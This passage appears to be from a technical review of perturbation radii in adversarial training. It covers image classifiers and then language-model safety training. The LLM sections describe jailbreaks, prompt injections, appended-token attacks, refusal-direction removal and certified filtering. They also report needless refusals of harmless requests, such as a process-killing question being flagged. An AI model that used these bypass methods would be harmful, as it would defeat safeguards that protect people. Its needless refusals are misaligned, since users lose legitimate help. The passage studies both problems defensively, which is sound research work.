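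In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had earlier searched for high-confidence images within random flat slices through training images, rather than starting from noise. A slice and a class region usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. So if slices need 30 dimensions to meet a region, the region has about 3,042. The paper reports dimensions above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, so the high figure for ordinary networks is unlikely to be merely a product of the noise.

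But Fort and colleagues also concluded that more robust networks have higher-dimensional class regions, the opposite of the 2026 result. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues measured robustness to data corruption instead of worst-case attacks. Whether more robust networks have higher- or lower-dimensional class regions evidently depends on the kind of robustness and perhaps on the method.

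The distances are another problem for the causal claim. For the lowest-dimensional manifolds, the average squared distance from a random image was about 600, roughly 200 times the squared length of an 8/255 change, and distances from natural images were only slightly smaller. Yet attacks within 8/255 still succeed against more than a quarter of test images in the most robust networks. An attack only has to make a wrong class the most probable one, and the distance to a region of 90% confidence is a poor measure of how close an image is to the boundary with a wrong class.

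The human side of the comparison is also incomplete, because a participation ratio of 10 describes a collection of photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. The full set of images people would confidently call cats must be more varied, though probably not enough to close a gap of thousands of dimensions.

### One altered image, two points of comparison

Jacobsen and colleagues noted in 2018 that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same altered image can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on which image it is compared with. In the experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, the altered x₁ still looks like x₁ but has the representation of x₂. The network reacted too strongly to the small change from x₁ and failed to react to the large difference from x₂.

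A small example shows how robust training can remove this failure and then bring it back. Suppose the true label depends on a feature s, which is 0.5 in plus images and −0.5 in minus images. A faint pattern t is 0.05 in plus images and −0.05 in minus images. An ordinary network computes s + 10t, which is 1 for plus and −1 for minus. Raising t by 0.2 in a minus image gives −0.5 + 10 × 0.15 = 1, the same score as a plus image, but the true label is still minus.

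Training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 favours a network that depends only on s. Every input with the score of a plus image is then a plus, so training removes the excessive invariance along with the excessive sensitivity. At a radius of 0.6, a perturbation can change the sign of s. If the data also contain an overly robust feature like the one in Tramèr and colleagues' model, training favours that feature instead, and the excessive invariance returns.

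This would explain why robust training helped in the feature experiments on photographs, with fairly small radii, and did harm on MNIST, with radii large enough to change a digit. The studies also measured different things:

| Study | What stays the same | Changes allowed | Effect of robust training on invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Final label | Within a norm ball around a digit | More excessive |
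| Engstrom and colleagues | Penultimate layer | From one photograph towards another's features, with and without a limit | Less excessive |
| Feather and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Unlimited, starting from noise | Less excessive, but still not human-like |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Confidence in one class | Unlimited, between photographs | Still excessive |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Confidence above 90% | Unlimited, starting from noise | Less excessive, by correlation |

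Tramèr and colleagues called their result compatible with that of Engstrom and colleagues, because a constant label does not limit how far the features move. The results in the last two rows are also compatible, because a class region can narrow in most directions and still contain a path from the goose towards every other photograph.

The explanation based on radius is still a hypothesis, and it does not account for the finding that MNIST networks trained at radii below 0.1 already agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. None of the five studies measured both label-changing images and matching features in the same networks over a range of radii. Repeating the feature-matching experiment on MNIST networks trained at radii from 0.1 to 0.4 would test the hypothesis directly. If it is correct, matches between different digits should become harder to find at first, then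 easier once the radius exceeds the class-change distance.

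## Can the radius or the distance be fitted to each input?

A separate radius for each input allows for differences between inputs, but not between directions around the same input. Researchers have fitted radii to individual inputs in training and certification. They have also changed what a model must do within the radius, and replaced the norm with a learned distance. All these methods need an estimate of how far an input can move before its true label changes, which they get from the model's own behaviour, the other training examples, or a second network.

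### Adjusting each image's radius during training

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a radius of 8 brightness levels is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. In one of their examples, a change within that radius makes a bird look like a deer. No training image of another class lies that close, so the problem is with altered images.

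Their method starts with a warm-up of 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set) at a common radius of 8. Without a warm-up, the untrained network would fail almost every attack and the radii would shrink rapidly. After the warm-up, the algorithm stores a radius for each image and updates it once per epoch:

1. It runs PGD at the stored radius plus 1.9 levels. If the network still gives the right label, this larger radius becomes the candidate.
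2. Otherwise it tries the stored radius, and if the network fails there too, the candidate is the stored radius minus 1.9.
3. The stored radius moves a tenth of the way to the candidate, so it changes by at most 0.19 levels per epoch.
4. The network trains on the image attacked at the new radius, or on the unaltered image if it misclassifies that.

The radius for an image that withstands every attack can grow from 8 levels to 27 in 100 epochs, while the radius for an image that fails every time drops to 4 levels in about 21 epochs. The average radius settled at about 11 levels.

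The table compares this method with training at a fixed radius. The models are WideResNet for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attacks use 1,000 PGD steps. On ImageNet they target a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist.

| Images | Training radius | Unaltered images | Attack at 8 | Attack at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fixed at 8 | 86.9% | 44.8% | not reported |
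| CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 91.3% | 46.5% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | fixed at 8 | 59.6% | 25.5% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | adaptive | 68.8% | 24.4% | not reported |
| ImageNet | fixed at 16 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet | adaptive | 62.7% | 54.6% | 22.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose in all three comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. At 8 levels, robustness changed little on the CIFAR datasets and improved on ImageNet, but at 16 levels the ImageNet network's robustness fell by 13 points. Some of that loss may be appropriate, because a change of 16 levels can alter what a photograph shows. Balaji and colleagues observed that images with small radii tended to look ambiguous and to change class visibly at 16 levels. They judged this by eye, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point loss it explains.

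### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set each radius from the network's margin, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong:

d(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖ : the network misclassifies x + δ }

Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, approximates this change for every correctly classified image. It runs PGD at the image's stored radius, then searches along the direction PGD found, repeatedly halving the interval to find the point where the answer changes. The distance to that point becomes the new radius. If the new radius is below a cap, d_max, the network trains on that point with the original label, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

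Ding and colleagues argue that training with a fixed radius can fail to increase an image's margin, its distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is 2 levels away from an image and training uses a radius of 8. An update can lower the highest loss within 8 levels and still move the boundary closer to the image. But if the radius is smaller than the margin, lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the margin. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of sampled training images had margins below 0.05 after training at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

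MMA training was also less sensitive to its main setting. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 levels lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 88.6% to 84.4%, while raising a fixed radius from 8 to 24 lowered it from 85.1% to 10.9%. Much of that drop came from starting at the full radius, since a network trained with a radius that was the same for every input but grew gradually to 24 reached 58.4%.

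The gain in robustness was small at 8 levels, where most researchers measure it. The network with a cap of 32 scored 47.2% under PGD, compared with 46.5% after fixed training at 8. The gain was larger at 16 levels, with 18.9% against 12.3%. TRADES, which balances accuracy and robustness in the loss, scored 52.9% at 8 levels. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA training did not improve on standard adversarial training under stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. The paper also adapts the radius to each example, but replaces the search with preset formulas that assign larger radii to examples that are already robust.

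### A model's margin is not the class-change distance

Instance-adaptive and MMA training both estimate a safe radius from the network's own mistakes, and this estimate can be too small. For example, the classifier that uses only the top-left pixel of the four-pixel picture, and outputs "falling" when that pixel is above 0.85, has a margin of 0.05 for a picture whose class-change distance ε*(x) is 0.35. MMA training can correct this error because it keeps pushing the boundary outward.

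It has no comparable way to correct a margin that is too large. In the overly robust features model of Tramèr and colleagues, the true label is the sign of x₁, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The feature x₂ is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 95.5% of cases. A classifier that reads x₁ has a margin of 0.5 on every input, which equals ε*(x). A classifier that reads x₂ has a margin of 1 on the inputs it gets right. With errors counted as 0, its average margin is 0.955, so maximising the average margin favours x₂, which stays the same when the true label changes.

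The cap can prevent this. If d_max is 0.5, every margin under x₁ has reached the cap, and x₂ only adds errors. If d_max is 1, each margin under x₁ is 0.5 short, and training favours x₂ unless the loss penalises an error more than 0.5/0.0455, or about 11, times as heavily as a margin that is 1 short. So choosing the cap raises the same problem as choosing a common radius.

The warm-up matters similarly in instance-adaptive training. In this model, a warm-up at 0.4 favours x₁, and the radii then stop growing near 0.5, where attacks start to succeed. A warm-up at 0.6 favours x₂, and attacks then fail until the radii approach 1. The algorithm treats each failed attack as evidence that the radius is safe.

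The network's own errors still contain some information about difficulty. Giraudon and colleagues show that for two-class logistic regression, the distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary depends only on the loss ℓ at that input and the length of the weight vector β:

r = −log(e^ℓ − 1) / ‖β‖

If ‖β‖ is 2, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a radius of 1.13 and a loss of 0.5 to a radius of 0.22. Deep networks showed a roughly similar relation, and the CIFAR-10 images with the highest losses also looked hard to classify. A per-input radius can therefore be used to detect images that are ambiguous from the start. But a clearly drawn digit has a low loss even if a few faint strokes would turn it into another digit.

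### Certified radii found by root-finding

*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) applies the same idea to certificates. Its method, ACERT, uses interval bound propagation to compute m(ε), the highest score any wrong class could reach within a radius ε minus the lowest score the right class could get. The certificate holds while m(ε) is negative. Since m(ε) never falls as ε grows, the certified radius is the value of ε at which m(ε) reaches zero. For example, a linear classifier with m(ε) = −0.6 + 3ε has a certified radius of 0.2.

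For a deep network the curve is not a straight line, so ACERT finds the zero with a standard root-finding algorithm, which usually needs 2 to 4 iterations. ACERT then trains the network on the worst-case scores at each image's own certified radius, up to a cap ε_max. Lowering m at that radius moves the zero outward, which increases the certified radius. Even with 2 iterations, a training step takes about 3.3 times as long as a FastIBP step, Nurlanov and colleagues' fixed-radius baseline.

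The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8.8/255. The average certified radius counts errors as 0 and is shown as a share of the cap. "Tuned" means the researchers also adjusted the weight of the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| ACERT | 62.2% | 41.8% |
| FastIBP, tuned | 62.8% | 40.7% |
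| ACERT, tuned | 64.6% | 41.2% |

Adaptive radii raised accuracy by 13 points before tuning but by less than 2 points after it, so adding ordinary loss could also have produced most of the first gain. The advantage was larger for more accurate networks. At 75% accuracy, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for FastIBP. Giraudon and colleagues warn that such an average depends on the mix of easy and hard images in the test set, because images far from any boundary contribute most to it.

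The MNIST results are a better test of whether the adapted radii are safe. With a cap of 0.4, ACERT classified 98.4% of digits correctly, and its average certified radius was 95% of the cap, or 0.38. For the average to be that high, at least 80% of the digits must have radii of 0.3 or more. Yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand and changed the correct label of 26% of them within a radius of 0.3. If the two sets of digits are comparable, at least 6% of digits have a certificate that covers an image with a different correct label. ACERT's radii reflect how large a change the network can be trained to ignore, which on MNIST is close to the cap on average.

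### Smoothing with noise that varies between inputs

Randomized smoothing already gives every input its own certified radius, but the standard deviation σ of the noise is the same for all of them. A small σ preserves accuracy but limits the radius. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote only proves that p_A is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This limit is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. It would help to use little noise for images near a boundary and more for images far from one.

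Choosing the best σ for each test image and then applying the formula of Cohen and colleagues does not produce a valid certificate. The formula assumes that the original and the altered image receive noise of the same width, but the altered image would get its own σ. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, point out that several published methods contain this mistake.

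In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ can invalidate the certificate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. With σ = 0.45, the typical length is 24.9. A base classifier could output "cat" when the noise is longer than 26.3 and "dog" when it is shorter. The smoothed classifier would then almost always output "cat" for an image assigned σ = 0.5 and "dog" for a nearly identical image assigned σ = 0.45.

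Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much σ can change before every certificate fails. Let σ₀ be the noise at the original image, σ₁ the noise at the altered one, and N the number of values per image. No certificate is possible, however small the alteration, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √( 1 − 2√( −log(1 − p_A) / N ) ).

A slightly tighter version of this bound gives the following limits for p_A = 0.999:

| Images | Smallest usable σ₁/σ₀ |
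|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.994 |

A similar limit applies when the altered image gets more noise. In practice the two values must be even closer, because these limits allow almost no distance between the images.

To restore the guarantee, Súkeník and colleagues require σ to vary slowly:

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

At distance a, the altered image's σ must then lie between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, so the certified radius is the largest distance at which both pass. But the restriction severely limits how much σ can vary between images. In their main experiments r is 0.01 or 0.02. No two CIFAR-10 images can be more than √3,072, or about 55, apart, so with r = 0.01 the largest σ for any image is at most 1.74 times the smallest.

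Súkeník and colleagues made the noise level σ grow with an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, reasoning that isolated images are usually far from a decision boundary. This improved certified accuracy for base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at radii just beyond the largest that constant noise can certify, but generally lowered it for 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet. They suggest that the method worked better on a two-dimensional toy dataset because Euclidean distance reflects differences in content better for the toy data than for images.

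*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the standard certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, even if it differs elsewhere. For example, if a selector provably picks the same σ everywhere within 0.8 of an image, and the formula for that σ gives a radius of 1.2, the certificate holds up to 0.8, the smaller of the two. σ can therefore jump between regions instead of changing slowly, but images near a jump get small certificates. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii with modest extra computation. Its method can also route images to existing smoothed models that specialise in different noise levels.

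The certified region is still a ball when σ varies between inputs. Noise that is wider in some directions than in others changes the region's shape, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) develops certificates for such noise. It also stresses that the original and altered inputs must have the same noise distribution, and that earlier fixes to input-dependent methods preserved the guarantee but reduced performance.

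The two-feature example, where the true label is the sign of s and t is irrelevant, shows what directional noise can add. Take the input x = (0.5, 0) and a classifier that reads the sign of s. With σ = 0.2 for both features, 99.4% of noisy copies keep the label and the certified radius is 0.5, which excludes (0.5, 3). If the noise on t has σ = 2 instead, the classifier gives the same answers, and the certificate covers every change with

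√( (δ_s/0.2)² + (δ_t/2)² ) < 2.5.

This region still extends 0.5 along s but now 5 along t, so it includes (0.5, 3). But choosing this noise requires knowing that t doesn't affect the label. If it did, noise that wide would destroy useful information or produce a certified region that includes inputs with different labels.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, keep σ fixed and speed up the calculation of each input's radius. They train a second network to predict from the unaltered image how the votes of the noisy copies would split. One pass through this network replaces up to 10,000 passes through the base classifier. To allow for prediction errors, they compare the network's predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images and choose a safety margin δ, which they then subtract from every predicted probability q_A:

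R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ)

With σ = 0.5 and q_A = 0.95, a δ of 0.03 reduces the radius from 0.82 to 0.70. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved more computation than its preparation required.

The guarantee is weaker in that it holds with high probability only for an image drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration images. An image that an attacker has already altered does not come from that distribution, so the predicted radius around it may be wrong. A certificate around the original image covers the smoothed classifier's answers to nearby images but does not cover the second network's answers to altered ones. RRISE also estimates only the radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, which does not show where the true label changes.

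### Taking the radius from the data

Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive robust loss sets each example's radius to half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The radii depend on the labels and the distance measure, not on what the network has learned, so they avoid the model's own errors, and an overly robust feature cannot enlarge them. The loss also suggests a form of data augmentation in which a model trains on extra points from each example's ball.

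Image datasets are too sparse for this rule to give safe radii. It would give every CIFAR-10 image an ℓ∞ radius of at least 27/255 and every MNIST digit one of at least 0.37, although smaller changes altered what people saw in some images. The model-based radii of Balaji and colleagues were much smaller on CIFAR-10, averaging 11/255.

### Letting the correct answer change inside the ball

Another option is to keep the ball and change what the model has to do inside it. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose local equivariance instead of local invariance, which means that the output should change in the same way as the true label probabilities do. If x′ is an altered version of x, p gives the true label probabilities, f gives the model's, and D is a distance between them, the two requirements are:

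- local invariance: minimise the largest D( p(x), f(x′) ) in the ball
- local equivariance: minimise the largest D( p(x′), f(x′) ) in the ball

A ball of radius 0.4 around the four-pixel picture includes a version whose rising diagonal is brighter. Local invariance requires the answer "falling" for that version, while local equivariance requires "rising". A model that always gives the true probabilities has no error under local equivariance at any radius, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Local equivariance handles differences between inputs as well as between directions, because the required answer changes wherever the true label does.

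The difficulty is that training data contain no labels for the altered inputs. By the triangle inequality,

D( p(x′), f(x′) ) ≤ D( p(x′), p(x) ) + D( p(x), f(x′) ).

The first term on the right is the change in the true label, which training cannot affect. Minimising the largest value of the second term is ordinary training for local invariance. This is a good substitute at a small radius, where the first term is close to zero. At a large radius, the bound is loose exactly where the two requirements differ. Tightening it requires labels for altered images, which Rauter and colleagues could not reliably get from an algorithm.

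### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

A learned distance can change the shape of the ball. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure the difference between two images by comparing the activations they produce in a neural network, instead of their pixels:

d(x, x′) = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖,

where φ(x) is the list of rescaled activations from several layers. They trained classifiers against the worst changes within a fixed radius of this distance. The resulting networks were more robust to several kinds of attack they had not met in training, including changes of colour and small spatial distortions. An ℓ∞ ball of the usual size contains few such changes.

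In the two-feature example, a good learned distance might use φ(s, t) = (s, 0.1t). The input (0.5, 3) is then only 0.3 away from x = (0.5, 0), while (0, 0), which has a different label, is still 0.5 away. A radius of 0.4 includes the harmless change and excludes the harmful one, which no ℓ2 ball around x can do. Because the network is nonlinear, the same perceptual radius can also correspond to a large pixel change in one image and a small one in another. The distance can adapt to directions and inputs, but all images still share the same radius. A distance that orders every pair of inputs correctly would already solve the classification task.

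The network that computes the distance can be attacked too. Suppose φ is the ordinary network's score from the earlier example, s + 10t. Raising the faint pattern t by 0.2 gives a minus image the same score as a plus image, so the altered image is at a learned distance of 2 from the original and 0 from a plus image. Training within a radius of 1 around the minus image would leave out this small change. Training within the same radius around the plus image would include the altered minus image and train the model to classify it as a plus.

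Engstrom and colleagues found both errors in an ordinary ResNet-50. Taking φ from an adversarially trained network should reduce these errors but not eliminate them, since Feather and colleagues found that such networks still have invariances that people don't share. The distance then also depends on the radius chosen to train that network.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the permitted changes from examples instead. The training data are pairs of images, such as the same scene in two kinds of light. A generator G learns to produce the altered image from the original x and a short code z, and the perturbation set is

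S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

If z describes the lighting, a large ε permits large changes in brightness across the whole picture but does not permit a new object. The set of permitted changes can have a different shape for each image, because the generator takes the image as an input. If the object stays the same within each training pair, the pairs are direct evidence of which changes preserve the label, unlike the success or failure of an attack. But a generator trained on lighting offers no protection against rotations or faint pixel noise, and a code with a larger norm than any in the training pairs may produce an image whose label nobody has checked.

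## Does the same choice arise in language models?

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Words can't change by small amounts as pixel values can, so instead of using a norm ball around the input, researchers limit the number of edited tokens, allow any paraphrase, or draw a ball around the vectors that the model computes from the text. In all three cases, they still have to choose how far the set extends. A safety measure that covers too small a set lets slightly altered harmful requests through, but if the set is too large, the model may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is known as over-refusal.

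### Distances between texts

The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, and the Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Replacing "with" by "without" in "Take the tablets with food" reverses the instruction but changes only one word. "Swallow these pills during meals" means the same as the original but differs from it in all five words. A Hamming ball around the original therefore contains the reversed instruction at radius 1 but does not contain the paraphrase until radius 5.

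A set of paraphrases avoids this problem by definition, but someone has to decide which texts belong in it. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), a study of attacks on the reasoning of language models, a second language model checks each word replacement. The researchers acknowledge that a question's meaning can change even if its final answer doesn't, so they also asked people to compare the questions. These people act as the oracle, as people did for altered digits.

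### A ceiling on robustness

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis on variations in input sequences, derives a limit that holds for any distance d between texts. Let h(x) be the model's output for input x, and let R(h) be the share of inputs for which the output stays the same everywhere within ε. If X and X′ are two inputs drawn independently at random, then

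R(h) ≤ 1 − P( h(X) ≠ h(X′) and d(X, X′) ≤ ε ).

To prove this, suppose X′ lies within ε of X and receives a different output. Then h is not robust at X, so the share of inputs where h is not robust, 1 − R(h), is at least the probability of drawing such a pair.

If that probability is 0.1, a model that makes no mistakes has a robustness of at most 0.9. A model can exceed 0.9 only by giving the same answer to both members of some pairs that need different answers.

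The true robustness can be far below the ceiling. For example, suppose ten equally likely prompts form five close pairs, with different outputs within each pair. The second draw is the first one's partner with probability 0.1 again, so the ceiling is 0.9. But every prompt has its partner inside its ball, so the actual robustness is 0. Two real prompts drawn at random are almost never a few edits apart, so the ceiling is close to 1 and nearly useless as an estimate.

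Maloyan also proves that the rate of undesirable outputs under attack is at most 1 − R(h), provided that the model produces none on unaltered inputs and the attack stays within ε. A model that refuses every request satisfies this bound perfectly, with R(h) = 1 and no undesirable outputs. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) are the attacks that matter most, but they usually fall outside the ε-ball, where the bound doesn't apply. Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to data for these attacks.

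### Training within a ball of vectors

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Searching for harmful token sequences is slow because tokens can only be swapped whole, whereas embeddings can move continuously. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore applied adversarial training to embeddings. For a prompt with tokens v₁ to v_n, the attacked input is

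E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, with ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ε for every i,

where E(v_i) is the embedding of token i. Ten gradient steps look for the changes δ that make a particular harmful answer most likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely at that point and the harmful answer less likely. One version, CAT, mixes in ordinary conversations so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Another, CAPO, instead penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

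The researchers set ε as a fraction of the average length of a model's embeddings. They drew balls only around harmful prompts and treated refusal as the correct answer throughout each ball. If a ball also contained a harmless request, the model would learn to refuse that request. The same problem arises with images when a ball contains a picture of another class.

At a small radius, however, the ball around a prompt may contain no other text. If the radius is 0.05 times the average embedding length, two embeddings of average length are within it only if the angle between them is less than 3 degrees, and few pairs of tokens are likely to be that close. The ball also excludes longer and shorter prompts, because it keeps the number of tokens fixed. Most of its points correspond to no text, and nobody can say what their true label is. Balls around two prompts can still overlap and pull the prompts'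 representations together, but at this radius the two prompts' embeddings would have to be within 6 degrees of each other at every position.

Even so, the training protected models against attacks that lie outside every ball because they add tokens. The table shows how often an automated attack that appends tokens succeeded on 40 harmful requests, how many of 40 harmless requests the models answered, and how many of 5,700 questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, they refused. R2D2 is an older method that trains on appended tokens instead of altered embeddings.

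| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | original | 25% | 97.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 65% | 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 90% | 2 |
| Gemma 2B | original | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 100% | 5 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 42.5% | 308 |

Differences in radius do not account for the over-refusal in these results. CAT used the same radius for Phi-3-mini and Gemma (0.1 according to the paper's text, 0.3 according to its appendix), but Phi-3-mini refused 14 of the harmless requests and Gemma refused none. R2D2, which has no embedding radius, refused the most.

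Xhonneux and colleagues trace R2D2's refusals to the wording of its training data, in which most harmful requests are commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite phrasing also made it comply with harmful requests. It had learned to respond to grammar, which predicts harm in the training data but is unrelated to harm in general. A larger perturbation radius around the same prompts would not correct that. They also found that models stopped answering harmless requests when the loss term that penalises harmful answers dominated training, so they capped that term.

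### Changing the radius

To isolate the effect of the radius, one would train the same model at several radii and count both harmful answers and needless refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO at radii between 0.00125 and 0.3, but they measured usefulness by MMLU accuracy and did not count refusals.

Their paper also describes the effect of a larger radius in two opposite ways. According to the main text, larger radii made the model more robust and less useful, but according to the appendix, raising the radius from 0.0125 to 0.1 increased MMLU accuracy from 0 to about 39% and made the attack easier. Other results in the paper do not settle which is right. Training without any attack barely changed accuracy, which fits the main text, but the CAPO model in the table kept 37.5% accuracy at a listed radius of 0.1, which fits the appendix. Guessing among four answers would give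 about 25% accuracy, so a model that scored 0 at one end of the range had stopped answering usefully.

A later theoretical result seems to favour large radii. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a simplified transformer that receives N worked examples of a linear relation and predicts the next value. An attacker alters the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding radius ε, the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

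(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σ_i are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches different directions. The bound falls as ε grows, which Fu and Wang give as the reason why training on embeddings protects against altered inputs.

Their formula for the trained model also reveals a cost. With one input dimension of variance 1, an embedding factor w and many examples, the prediction is approximately

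w² / (w² + ε²) × the right answer.

For w = 1, the model predicts 80% of the right value at ε = 0.5, 50% at ε = 1 and 10% at ε = 3. If w stays fixed, a very large radius produces a model that always predicts 0. No attack can change that prediction, and the last term of the bound absorbs its error, which is constant. The bound can therefore fall while the model becomes useless.

Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 for six models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model.

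| Model | Attack success, before and after CAT | Answers preferred, before and after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6%, 7.4% | 91.0%, 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2%, 20.6% | 91.1%, 77.1% |

The same nominal radius lowered Mistral's score by 75 points and Qwen's by 14. The scores do not separate the effect of refusals from that of poorer answers in either model.

Fu and Wang then added a penalty that makes the stretching factors more equal, keeping the radius the same. For Vicuna 7B, another of the six, the share of preferred answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while attack success rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they had also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and varying the strength of the penalty made little difference, so the lower weight may explain much of the gain.

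For attacks that append tokens, the length of the addition is also a radius, and training may protect against additions much longer than those it used. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues in which training on additions of one length also protected against quadratically longer ones. *MixAT* (2025) trains on some token-level attacks alongside perturbed embeddings, which exposes the model to real text as well as to points between texts.

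### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the vectors in later layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites evidence that these vectors encode meaning and behaviour, and that changing them can steer what a model writes. A ball around these vectors might match differences in meaning better than a ball around embeddings, but its points are even harder to relate to any text.

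Training in one region of this space can also leave a model vulnerable in another. Language models encode refusal largely along a single direction, which an attacker with access to a model's internals can remove. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) found that latent adversarial training made Llama 2 7B more resistant to this attack when the direction came from another model. But when the direction came from the trained model itself, the model was more vulnerable than versions trained by ordinary safety fine-tuning or with perturbed embeddings.

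*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) uses the refusal direction itself as the perturbation, instead of searching a whole ball for one. The trained models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions, so robust training does not have to cause many needless refusals. But the paper warns that setting the component along this direction to zero can push the hidden vectors of Llama 3 8B outside the range that ordinary text produces, because that component is not near zero even for harmless prompts.

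### Certified filtering of prompts

A filter that works on tokens avoids the problem of vectors that correspond to no text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defense against attackers who append up to d tokens to a harmful prompt P. The procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt it receives and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these, the procedure flags the prompt. When an attacker has appended at most d tokens, one of the checked prompts is P itself, so if the filter flags P, the procedure will also flag the altered prompt.

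The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, whatever the value of d. That second rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task and tested on 120 harmful prompts. The certificate covers only additions to a prompt, so it does not apply when an attacker rewords the request.

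The allowance d corresponds to the radius. Increasing it adds versions of each prompt to check, so with a fixed filter the number of harmless prompts flagged can rise but not fall. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the 21 checks for d = 20 would flag about 2% of harmless prompts. If the attacker may insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 20 tokens long, there are 1,351 versions to check, and the rate would be 74%.

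Measured rates were much lower, partly because versions of the same prompt resemble one another. With DistilBERT and one inserted block of tokens, false alarms rose from 0% at d = 0 to 1.7% at d = 10 (2 of 120 prompts) and stayed there up to d = 30. With up to six tokens inserted anywhere, the rate was 0.8%, but the time per prompt rose from 0.01 to 28 seconds. Llama 2 made more mistakes as the number of versions grew, and Kumar and colleagues limited the block to 12 tokens when the attacker could insert it anywhere.

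Some false alarms follow from the certificate itself. Xhonneux and colleagues' harmless requests include "Tell me how to kill a linux process", which becomes "Tell me how to kill" without its last three words. If each word counts as one token, any procedure that flags the shorter version and guarantees detection after three added tokens must also flag the harmless request. The three words change the true label, just as a large enough change to a digit does.

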